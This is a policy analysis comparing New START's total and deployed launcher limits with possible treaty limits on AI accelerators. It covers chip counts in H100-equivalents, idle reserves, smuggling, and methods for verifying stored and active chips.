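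On 5 February 2026, the day New START expired, President Trump called it a badly negotiated deal and said he wanted a new one instead of an extension. Negotiators had reportedly discussed keeping to the limits informally for six months, but the White House press secretary said she knew of no such agreement. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, then told a disarmament forum in Geneva that the treaty had placed "unilateral constraints" on the United States. TRT World listed reactivating submarine tubes as a possible next step.

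That same week Gottemoeller, the former American negotiator, warned the Senate that Russia might begin a rapid upload campaign. She argued that a one-year extension would give the United States time to prepare for China's build-up without having to deal with a Russian upload at the same time.

Reports differ on whether the United States has expanded its deployed force. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported on 10 February that the Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. If so, the Navy must have used empty working tubes, because the money to reopen converted tubes was for work after 1 March. But *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* reported no sign by late September that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers. In October, Howard's *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (2026)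 still listed 20 operational tubes on each submarine. Howard is an American naval officer, so this is reasonable evidence that the Navy had not finished reopening the converted tubes across the fleet.

The lack of visible change is weaker evidence about warheads than about launchers. The two countries no longer exchange data or inspect each other's missiles, and a submarine with eight warheads on each missile looks the same from above as one with four. Even before the treaty expired, American officials judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, which it could have done without adding launchers.

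The known American preparations were for converted tubes and bombers, which no longer counted toward the limit. Neither of Congress's two measures concerned the 50 empty silos, the only part of the American reserve under the total limit that could provide a lasting increase. Restoring the tubes would not provide a lasting increase, because the Navy plans to replace its 14 Trident submarines with 12 Columbia-class boats that have 16 tubes each. That would leave it with 192 tubes, 88 fewer than it has in working order now and 144 fewer than if it restored them all.

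Talks on a replacement treaty had not begun by late September. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an August report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant on the first six months without limits, cited a source who said there was no dialogue and Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. Washington wants China to take part, but China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. American officials have denied that there is an informal agreement to keep to the old limits. On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said any negotiation would take a long time.

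## What it means for an AI accelerator to be in reserve

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations that train and run AI models. New START counted a silo as deployed if it contained a missile, and inspectors could check by looking inside. No test for accelerators is as simple. An accelerator might be boxed in a warehouse, in a rack without power, switched on but idle, or doing work that an agreement allows. In the first three cases it is in reserve, because its owner has it but isn't using it. In the fourth it is in use, but its owner could still switch it to forbidden work, perhaps within minutes.

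### From the factory to a training run

Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model by running it over huge amounts of data. For the most capable models, this takes thousands of accelerators working together. Running a finished model is called inference. An agreement would probably restrict large training runs and allow most inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes this approach. Its draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed.

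| State of the accelerator | Time until it could join a large training run | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Made but unsold | About six weeks to six months after sale, if a site is ready | The maker's accounts and shipments |
| In storage | Weeks if a powered building has room, otherwise until one does | Purchase records and little else |
| Installed without power | Until the power arrives, plus some days of testing | The building and its cooling equipment, but no heat |
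| Powered and idle | Minutes to hours | A low power draw |
| Running a permitted task | Minutes to hours, or longer if its network is too slow for training | High power draw and heat, but not the task |
| Running a restricted task | None | The same as for a permitted task |

Only the first time in the table comes from published figures, in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The document assumes that chips go live between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia, the largest maker of accelerators, records their sale, with a median of about one quarter. The other times are rough judgements based on the work that remains at each stage.

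Training can be quick once the chips are running. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators would take two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. At the same rate, 10,000 of them would take about 28 hours, and 100,000 could finish a run a hundred times larger in twelve days. Most of the delay in using a large reserve would therefore come from delivering, installing and powering the chips.

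Stored chips are the hardest to detect from outside. Ten thousand H100s fit into 1,250 eight-chip servers, which a warehouse could easily hold. They would have cost roughly $310 million in 2025, so the purchase would probably leave records, but in storage they draw no electricity. In use, they would need about 17.5 megawatts, based on Epoch AI's method of multiplying each chip's maximum power by 2.5 to cover the rest of the data centre.

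Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, partly from the size of the buildings and the power they draw. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. These estimates are for data centres, and a warehouse would show far fewer signs of the chips inside.

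An installed accelerator without power is only slightly easier to detect. Satellites can show a new building and its cooling equipment, but a hall full of unpowered chips looks the same from above as an empty one. Once the power is on, the site's electricity use gives some idea of how hard the chips are working, but a site with all its chips at half load could draw about as much as one with half its chips at full load and the rest switched off.

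An outsider would have the most trouble telling permitted work from restricted work, because both use power and produce heat. Inspectors inside the building could do better. Scher and colleagues point out that training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. An agreement could require slow network cables at sites that are supposed to run only finished models. The owner would then have to rewire the site before training there and, as with the converted submarine tubes, the question is how long it would take to undo the change.

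### How many accelerators there are

Accelerators differ so much in computing power that a simple count is not very informative, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates totals in this unit from company accounts, analysts' reports and news coverage. It is meant to count every chip delivered and ready to install, even if not yet running, and it does not subtract retired chips. It therefore estimates the total stock, including the reserve. Most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

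In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million by the end of 2025, which suggests that the stock was larger. If Nvidia's share was a little over 60 per cent, as Epoch AI has also estimated, the world total was around 20 million.

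The stock tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. If sales follow the more recent trend throughout 2026, the total stock will reach between 40 and 55 million by the end of the year, depending on which figure for 2025 is right. This is an extrapolation, but it shows how quickly a fixed ceiling on the stock would go out of date.

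Most of these chips are in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in October 2026, based on customs records, that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone there and about 10 per cent had gone to China, including chips made in China. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025.

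The owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, so a count by owner would attribute almost no chips to either. An agreement between governments could avoid this problem by counting every chip in a country's territory, though it would then have to decide how to treat chips that a foreign company rents over the internet.

### Why owners have idle accelerators

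Rapid growth creates a reserve even if every owner wants to use all its chips immediately. If the stock grows 2.5 times a year, about a fifth of all the computing power ever sold was sold in the last three months. With a typical delay of three months between sale and operation, that fifth is not yet running. The share would be about a tenth with Epoch AI's shortest delay and more than a third with its longest. This rough calculation, which assumes that other makers' chips take as long to install as Nvidia's, suggests a reserve of several million H100-equivalents.

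Shortages of power and buildings can make the wait longer. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast that his biggest problem was power and the speed of construction. Without new sites, he said, a company might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" (Techzine, *Satya Nadella*). This was a hypothetical, but he then said it was his problem at the time because he lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings that already have power and the other necessary equipment (TechRadar, *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*). The remark is good evidence that a large buyer had chips it could not use, but not of how many.

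Chipmakers also hold unsold stock. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s, an upgraded version of the H100, in stock in January 2026. Chinese buyers had by then ordered more than two million. That month the US government issued a rule allowing H200 exports to China case by case, so an export licence could add part of Nvidia's inventory to China's computing power within months. A treaty would have to specify which country's total included such chips before they were sold and while they were in transit.

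Outsiders cannot easily measure this stock. Nvidia and AMD report the dollar value of their inventories but not the number of chips in them. To convert dollars into chips, Epoch AI has to estimate how much each chip costs to make and what share of the inventory is accelerators.

Export controls can also leave chips without a buyer. AMD had designed its MI308 chip for the Chinese market, but new American rules blocked its export in April 2025. AMD took an $800 million charge that quarter, according to You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*.

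The opposite effect, in which buyers stockpile chips before a rule cuts them off, is plausible but harder to show. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China under the export rules, rose from about 139,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to 325,000 in the last. Chinese companies may have been buying ahead of tighter rules, or they may just have wanted more chips, as companies everywhere did that year. Neither these sales nor the H200 orders show whether the buyers stored any of the chips.

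Smuggled chips are a separate difficulty, because no official inventory would include them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. Many of these chips are probably in use, since anyone who paid smugglers for them presumably wanted to use them. But the gap of 1.3 million between the low and high estimates would be a problem for any count of China's total, and the Chinese government may not know the true figure either.

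Accelerators also break, so operators need spares. Some spares are already in a rack and powered, ready to replace a failed chip during a training run, while others are stored in boxes. A few spares in each building could add up to a large number across a company, although it would be odd for a company to keep a large share of such expensive chips only for repairs.

Retired chips may become a larger part of the reserve. IFP found that earlier generations were used to train the most advanced models for roughly four years. After that they can still do less demanding work, so few of the chips sold since 2023 are likely to be out of service yet. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 700,000 of its older A100s in 2022, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. That is less than 2 per cent of the world stock at the end of 2025, and the percentage shrinks every quarter.

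The percentage may be the wrong measure, though. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Someone who bought a twentieth of those A100s second-hand and networked them could exceed the draft's training limit in a day or two. Old accelerators are thus more like the disused American silos than they seem, because they still work even if their owners have no plans for them.

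### The trouble with H100-equivalents

New START could count a silo as one launcher whatever missile it was built for. Counting accelerators this way would produce absurd results because they differ so much in computing power. Epoch AI's figures for 2024 include about 963,000 H20s, which together have the computing power of only 144,000 H100s. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's own accelerators (TPUs), shipped about 800,000 of them, equal to 2 million H100s and about 14 times the computing power of those H20s.

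A limit on the number of chips would also give a country a reason to replace old chips with new ones. In one quarter, the number of chips Broadcom shipped rose by about 65 per cent, but their total computing power doubled because Google had moved to a more powerful chip.

Converting to H100-equivalents solves this problem but creates others, starting with the choice of number format. Accelerators can store numbers using different numbers of binary digits, or bits. An 8-bit format is less precise than a 16-bit one, but most modern chips can process it about twice as fast. Epoch AI compares chips by their top speed with 8-bit numbers, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100. Scher and colleagues use the 16-bit speed, which is 989 trillion. Alternatively, they multiply the 989 by 16, the number of bits, which gives the H100 a score of 15,824.

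For most chips the choice makes no difference, because they handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, as the H100 does, and so their ratio to the H100 is the same in both formats. It matters for a chip that is no faster at 8-bit than at 16-bit. A chip that performed 989 trillion operations per second in both formats would count as one H100-equivalent under the draft treaty but only half of one in Epoch AI's data. A country with a million of these chips would therefore declare a million H100-equivalents under the treaty's method, or 500,000 under Epoch AI's.

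Some chipmakers do not publish the necessary figures. You et al. found specifications for Huawei's Ascend 910B ranging from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, depending on the version. On those figures, 400,000 of these chips equal 113,000 to 162,000 H100s. You et al. found no 8-bit figure for the newer 910C, so they assumed it was twice the 16-bit figure. Two governments could agree on the number of Huawei chips and still disagree by about a third on their total computing power.

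The standard conversion leaves out memory. An accelerator has to fetch a model's numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, and during inference the fetching often takes longer than the calculation. Epoch AI counts an H200 as one H100 because their processors are equally fast, even though the H200 has more memory.

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring for any group of chips that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing power or memory, and it sets the memory threshold at 1,280 gigabytes. The memory test matters for chips like the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H100's computing power but 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the H100. If the draft counted only computing power, an owner could keep 106 H20s in one place without monitoring. The memory test reduces that to 13.

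The speed of the connections between chips also matters, because a large model has to be spread across many of them. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that measures how well hardware runs AI models, taking memory and connections into account. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6 times. A country could therefore have gained a good deal of useful capacity by replacing its chips with better-connected ones, even if its stock stayed at the same number of H100-equivalents.

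The unit is still useful. Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy but says that operations per second remain the most useful single measure. Scher and colleagues also think that operations per second matter more than memory for training, which is the draft treaty's main concern. But an agreement would need a fixed table of values for each type of chip, just as START had an agreed number of warheads for each type of missile. It would also need a procedure for adding new types of chip.

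### What published proposals count

Proposals for limiting AI usually start from what the chips are doing. In an early and detailed version, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), software on each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model in the chip's memory, and the developer would keep enough records to prove to an inspector how it had trained that model. An idle chip would have no model to copy. Because someone could train a model on chips that no inspector knew about, the design also included monitoring the supply chain to prevent anyone from building up a large stock of untracked chips. In this scheme, the reason to track stored accelerators is to ensure that the checks on use cover all of them.

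*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023) comes closer to counting only use. Owners of advanced hardware would report to their own governments and to an international agency how much AI computation they performed, and member countries would accept legal limits on computation. The owner of a data centre that stood idle all year would report zero, however many accelerators it contained. Such a limit would restrict how much computation a country performed in a given year, but not its capacity to perform more the next.

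Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI, which variously rely on the chips themselves, equipment outside them, and people such as whistleblowers. The methods they analyse include measuring how much computing a site does with sensors, tapping its network, and repeating part of a declared task to see whether the result matches. These could help show that an installed chip is idle or doing permitted work. A chip stored in a warehouse does no computing and sends no network traffic, so it would have to be found another way.

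A registry, by contrast, can track chips that are not in use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which would begin by giving each advanced chip a unique identifier and having makers, sellers and resellers report every transfer. A chip would stay on the register whether it was running, idle or in a box, much as New START's database tracked stored missiles, but the register alone would not show which. The proposal would add some general information about data centres and cloud computing jobs, and its eventual aim is to keep members from using their chips for excessively risky training.

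The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers the reserve most thoroughly. It applies to any group of accelerators above the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, and chips in the same place count as a group even if they aren't connected. Three H100 servers in one building, with 24 chips in total, would exceed the threshold. All such groups would have to be in declared facilities. Each country would submit a register of the chips within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, listing locations, types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. Before moving any of the chips, it would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, whereas under New START most notices came up to five days after the event.

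The draft also has rules for most of the states in the table above. New chips would be monitored from the factory until they were installed at a declared site, which covers unsold stock. Broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage parts from them without permission. If inspectors could not be sure what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off, and inspectors or approved equipment would keep checking that it stayed off.

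The main omission is smaller groups of chips, since a country could keep sets of up to 16 H100s outside the declared facilities. The draft forbids splitting up a larger group to get under the threshold, or moving chips between sites to avoid monitoring, but Scher and colleagues admit that groups this small would be hard to find.

Although the draft would count nearly every accelerator, it does not limit how many a country may own. Its fixed limits apply to the size of training runs. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips, which would lengthen a country's breakout time, but they did not think the benefit clearly justified giving up the chips' permitted uses. Their closest provision to a limit on reserves would let the treaty's governing council, at first only the United States and China, cap annual accelerator production. The cap would let countries replace ageing chips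 and expand modestly, while preventing them from stockpiling chips that they could use soon after leaving the treaty.

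## Whether a total limit and an active limit would work for accelerators

New START's structure, applied to chips, would set two limits. A country could own at most T accelerators, measured in H100-equivalents, and have at most A of them active at once, with A lower than T. A country running exactly A chips could hold T minus A in reserve, and one running fewer could hold more, just as Russia could keep more than 100 empty launchers because it deployed so few missiles.

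Nobody appears to have proposed pairing a limit on chips owned with a lower limit on chips in use, so the idea is an extrapolation from New START. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling or verifying AI development between countries. Four of them limit the number of operations in a training run, and two of those also limit processing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second, or about what 10,000 and 100,000 H100s can do. None has separate limits for chips owned and chips in use. The cap in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* applies to the computation used to develop an AI system, not to the number of chips.

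An agreement would have to define "active". A broad definition would count any chip that is switched on and calculating, whatever the task. A narrow one would count only chips doing restricted work, such as a large training run. Compliance with the broad definition would be much easier to check, but that definition would also limit ordinary uses of AI.

### A worked example

Suppose that A is 100,000, on the broad definition. New START's ratio of 8 to 7 then makes T about 114,300, which leaves a reserve of about 14,300. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, but chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40 per cent of that speed. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds. If a country switched on its whole reserve for that long, the extra computation would be:

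14,300 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations

The 100,000 active chips would perform about 10²⁶ operations in the same time, seven times as many as the reserve, so using the reserve would speed up the country's training by a seventh. A run of 10²⁷ operations, the threshold for a ban in two of the eight proposals, would take 253 days instead of 289.

That is a modest gain for a country trying to overtake a rival. But AI agreements mostly aim to prevent training runs above a certain size, and for that the number of chips matters more than the ratio. In about two days, these 14,300 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations, which is the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

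The example is also small. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI alone had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. The United States has roughly 14 million, if its share of the world stock matches its share of deliveries. With A set at 14 million, the same ratio would allow a reserve of 2 million, more than OpenAI's supply at the end of 2025. In 30 days those chips could perform 2 × 10²⁷ operations, more than any of the eight proposals would allow in one training run.

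The ratio of 8 to 7 has no special merit for chips. It allows an eighth of the stock to be idle, but at recent growth rates about a fifth of all the computing power ever sold is still waiting to be installed. Ordinary delivery delays could therefore put a country over the limit. These delays would matter less once the total limit stopped the stock from growing, because only replacements would then be waiting.

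The structure works worst for a halt on training. Suppose two countries agree to stop all large training runs but let each other use 1,000 chips for small experiments. A would then be 1,000 on the narrow definition. If T stayed at 114,300, more than 99 per cent of the stock would count as a training reserve, and a country that broke the agreement could multiply its training capacity by 114. To restore the ratio, T would have to fall to about 1,140, and each country would have to give up nearly all its chips, including those that serve users. If A were zero, the ratio would require each country to own no chips. If T stayed at 114,300 instead, each country could hold all of those chips in reserve, as if New START had banned deployed missiles but let each side keep 800 empty silos.

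### Five conditions that held for launchers

The total limit restricted nuclear breakout because launchers had some convenient properties, and accelerators lack most of them.

| Condition | Launchers | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| New units take a long time to make | Months for a silo, years for a submarine | Millions of H100-equivalents leave factories each quarter |
| Outsiders can see them | Satellites can see silos and submarines | Satellites can see large data centres but not stored chips |
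| A loaded unit differs physically from an empty one | Inspectors can look for the missile | Meters show whether a chip is running, not what it is doing |
| The reserve takes a long time to activate | Several years to refill 50 silos | Minutes to weeks if power is available |
| A unit's capacity stays the same | A silo still holds one missile | Hardware and algorithms keep improving |

Production is the largest difference between launchers and accelerators. Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. At that rate, it ships the equivalent of the 14,300-chip reserve in about 16 hours. A country with access to working factories would hardly need a reserve to break out of the limits.

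An agreement could slow production because few companies can make these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, only three companies make the fast memory that accelerators need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. They think that if governments failed to track production, they could stop it altogether. But an idle factory is also a reserve, since its owner could restart it after leaving the agreement. This may be why the draft by Scher and colleagues is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Members could normally sell each other chips, but every member of the governing council would have to consent to each sale of equipment. Most production is in Taiwan, and neither the United States nor China could simply sign on its behalf. Scher and colleagues suggest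 that Taiwan could declare itself bound, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A site's visibility depends on how much heat it produces. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 megawatts and large cooling equipment, typically towers on the ground. The building could be as small as 2,000 square metres, and only about 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so the site would stand out. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Four is a very small sample, but the result is consistent with smaller sites needing less conspicuous cooling.

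None of this applies to stored chips, because they give off no heat. Under New START, by contrast, satellites could see an empty silo as easily as a full one.

How easily inspectors could tell active chips from reserve chips depends on the definition of "active". If every chip that is switched on counts, the test is almost as simple as checking whether a launcher holds a missile, because a chip without power cannot compute. If only chips used for training count, inspectors need to know what each chip is computing, and its owner has commercial and military reasons not to tell them.

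Negotiators could lengthen activation time by banning installed reserves and requiring owners to keep idle chips in warehouses, away from any building with spare power. Owners would then need weeks instead of minutes to use them. Negotiators could also require owners to store the cables and power supplies separately. The US Air Force did the opposite when it kept its 50 empty silos connected and ready for missiles.

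The last condition is that a unit's capacity stays the same. Measuring in H100-equivalents adjusts the count for faster chips, because a chip that is 2.5 times as fast counts as 2.5. But a reserve of the same capacity then needs fewer chips, so it gets easier to store and hide with each generation. The reserve in the example would be 14,300 H100s but only about 5,700 of the accelerators Broadcom shipped that quarter.

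Better algorithms are harder to allow for, because they reduce the computation needed for a given result on every chip, old or new. If that amount halved each year, to take an illustrative rate, then in a little under three years 14,300 chips could do what 100,000 can do now. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a falling requirement to force governments to keep lowering their thresholds. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms and more efficient chips for the same reason. Nothing comparable happened to launchers while New START was in force, since a silo that held one missile in 2011 still held one in 2026.

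Accelerators are more like spare missiles than launchers. They come from a factory, fit in a warehouse, and do nothing until someone installs them. The closest equivalent to a launcher is a data centre with power and cooling, which Satya Nadella of Microsoft said was in shorter supply than chips. New START's negotiators left spare missiles uncapped and limited launchers, which were slow to build and easy to see, so a treaty that followed the same approach for AI would limit data centres.

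### Four simpler limits

The two-limit structure also has to improve on single limits, which are easier to negotiate.

A total limit alone would work best if governments could count chips but could not tell what the chips were doing. Each side would know the most chips the other could use in a breakout, whether those chips were training a model or in storage. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, argue that American export rules should aim to keep the country's total computing power ahead of China's instead of keeping China's chips a generation behind. Their proposal uses the same measure as a total limit, though it is a policy for one country and not an agreement.

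A total limit low enough to prevent large training runs would also remove most of the chips that serve users. An equal limit would also be uneven in its effects. If the United States and China could each own 5 million H100-equivalents, the United States would have to remove nearly two thirds of its stock, while China, which has roughly 2 million, could more than double its own. New START's limit on deployed missiles and bombers was also uneven, though less so, because it required cuts only from the United States.

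The case for an active limit alone is strongest for a short pause. Nobody would have to destroy or move anything, and inspectors could learn most of what they needed from electricity meters. A government might sign more readily if it could restart its chips within hours of the other side cheating. But the other side could restart just as fast, and both could keep buying chips during the pause. Russia objected to the first American outline of New START on similar grounds.

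A limit on the size of training runs addresses the danger most directly and leaves the most room for useful work. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer planning a run of more than 10²² operations would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Companies could keep serving existing models on any number of monitored chips.

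Choosing a threshold for training is difficult. The bans that Koopmanschap and Barten list start anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold range, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. A limit on training also doesn't reduce a country's computing capacity, so a country that broke out of the agreement could immediately use every chip it owned.

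A limit on data-centre power would come closest to the launcher limit. Ideally, it would cap something that takes time to build and that outsiders can partly see, without requiring inspectors to identify any chips. A country with a huge stock of chips could run only as many as its permitted sites could power. None of the eight proposals sets a numerical limit on power, although five would monitor electricity use to find hidden sites.

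A fixed power limit would allow more computing over time because chips need less and less power for the same work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents on about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 386,000 on 0.6 a year later and 1.7 million on 1.9 a year after that. The power for each H100-equivalent fell from about 1.9 kilowatts to 1.1 in two years. A country limited to 0.2 gigawatts could have raised its computing power by about 70 per cent over that period just by replacing its chips. Negotiators could lower the limit on a schedule, but they would have to guess in advance how fast efficiency would improve. They would also need to separate AI from other users of electricity, such as smelters and cryptocurrency mines.

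How useful an active limit on powered chips would be depends on what inspectors can see. If they can tell which chips are training, a limit on training runs would work better because it doesn't restrict other uses. If they can't, the active limit is a crude substitute. The total limit has a clearer purpose in both cases because it caps what a country could use on the day it stopped cooperating. Combining a total limit with a limit on training runs would therefore probably be more useful than copying New START's total and active limits, unless monitoring was so weak that both sides trusted only electricity meters.

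### Treaty rules that carry over

The rules New START used to track equipment are easier to adapt than its numbers.

| New START's rule | Version for accelerators | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Non-deployed missiles only at declared kinds of site | Reserve chips only in declared warehouses | Any dry building can hold chips |
| Transit for at most 30 days | Transit for a few days, with notice in advance | Chips travel in ordinary lorries |
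| A unique identifier for each missile | A register of every chip | Millions of chips are already in use |
| Counting from the factory gate | Counting from the chip factory onwards | Several factories contribute to one accelerator |
| Conversion out of the count | Destruction only | Owners may be able to reverse software changes |

Seven of the eight proposals, among them *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), include a register of chip locations. A register would not be enough if chips could be in transit for 30 days, the limit under New START. Chips could take two weeks to reach a secret data centre, perform 10²⁴ operations within days of being installed, and leave again before anyone was entitled to ask about the missing shipment.

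The practice of counting items when they leave the factory would also need adjustment. A missile is recognisable when it leaves its final assembly plant, but an accelerator combines a processor and memory from different factories. The draft by Scher and colleagues would monitor those parts from manufacture through packaging, testing and assembly. Otherwise a country could stockpile processors and memory separately and join them later.

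The rule on conversion needs to change the most. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a combination of new firmware (the software built into a chip), better security and operating licences could restrict existing chips to inference. If chips altered in this way no longer counted towards the limit, the two governments could easily repeat the argument over the converted B-52Hs and submarine tubes. Some companies also make chips specially for inference, but the same paper warns that these may need further work to make them bad enough at training. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a safer rule, which counts a chip until its destruction is certified. Removing a new chip from the count this way would be very expensive, though it would be cheap for a worn-out one.

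### Checking stored and idle chips

Most research on verification concerns chips that are running. Stored chips need other methods, some of which are older and better tested.

A government can check the location of a working chip by timing a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the delay before the chip replies sets an upper bound on its distance from the server, since no signal travels faster than light. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where researchers judged five kinds of location check by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and signal timing passed. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did.

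Inspectors would have to check reserve chips in person, because a chip in a box can't respond to a signal. The lack of a response doesn't show whether the chip is in the declared warehouse, has been smuggled elsewhere, or is running in a data centre with no outside connection.

Inspectors could open a random sample of boxes instead of all of them. The 14,300 chips in the example would fill about 1,790 eight-chip servers. If the owner had secretly replaced 5 per cent of the servers with dummies, inspectors who opened 60 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy. New START inspectors relied on the same principle when they chose one missile at a base and counted its warheads. A random check is less likely to detect a small removal. If the owner had replaced only ten servers, opening 60 would reveal a dummy less than a third of the time.

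Inspectors would also need to confirm that each chip was the one listed on the register. A serial number on the casing is easy to copy, and location checks usually rely on a secret key stored in the chip, which a skilled owner might extract. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics instead. Their prototype recognised chips it had already measured with up to 100 per cent accuracy, though only in small tests. To use this method, inspectors would probably have to switch on a sample of the stored chips.

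Between visits, seals and cameras could do most of the monitoring. A tamper-evident seal shows whether someone has opened a door, though it doesn't stop them from doing so. Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear facilities worldwide. A warehouse of boxed chips is easy to seal because nobody routinely needs to go in. Data centres are harder because technicians constantly replace parts, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists tamper-proof enclosures for servers among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

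Power is the obvious thing to measure for installed chips that are supposed to be off. An inspector could disconnect a hall at its main supply and seal the switch. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort for any monitored site, since one operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point. Meters would be less conclusive for a hall that was partly in use. To tell whether the electricity matched the declared work, an analyst would need to know how efficiently the chips could do that work, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also counts as an open problem.

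Mechanisms inside the chip could eventually make the reserve slow to activate, though unlike seals and inspectors, they are not ready yet. Under one design that Koopmanschap and Barten mention, a chip would work only with a valid licence, which its firmware could check without an internet connection. If both governments had to approve each licence, a country could not start using its reserve just by plugging it in. But its engineers would have physical access to the chips and plenty of time to get past the licence check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects owners to be able to get around such methods until research has made substantial progress. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that hold up against a capable state cheating in secret, and they know of little progress since.

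### Hidden chips

All these methods apply to chips that a government has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many might be missing. Of 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, without naming owners, and 3.4 million to small or unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's survey of large data centres identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the chips.

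Smuggling adds to the doubt. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that $3 billion in chips reached China through Malaysia. At 2025 prices, that sum would buy nearly 100,000 H100s, about seven times the reserve in the worked example.

A limit on the reserve means little if the error in the count is larger than the reserve. The gap between New START's total and deployed limits was 100 launchers, and each side could count the other's silos and submarine tubes almost exactly. If the total limit, T, were 114,300 chips, a million missing chips would be nearly nine times the permitted stock. Even if the limits allowed 14 million active chips and 2 million in reserve, a million missing chips would equal half the reserve.

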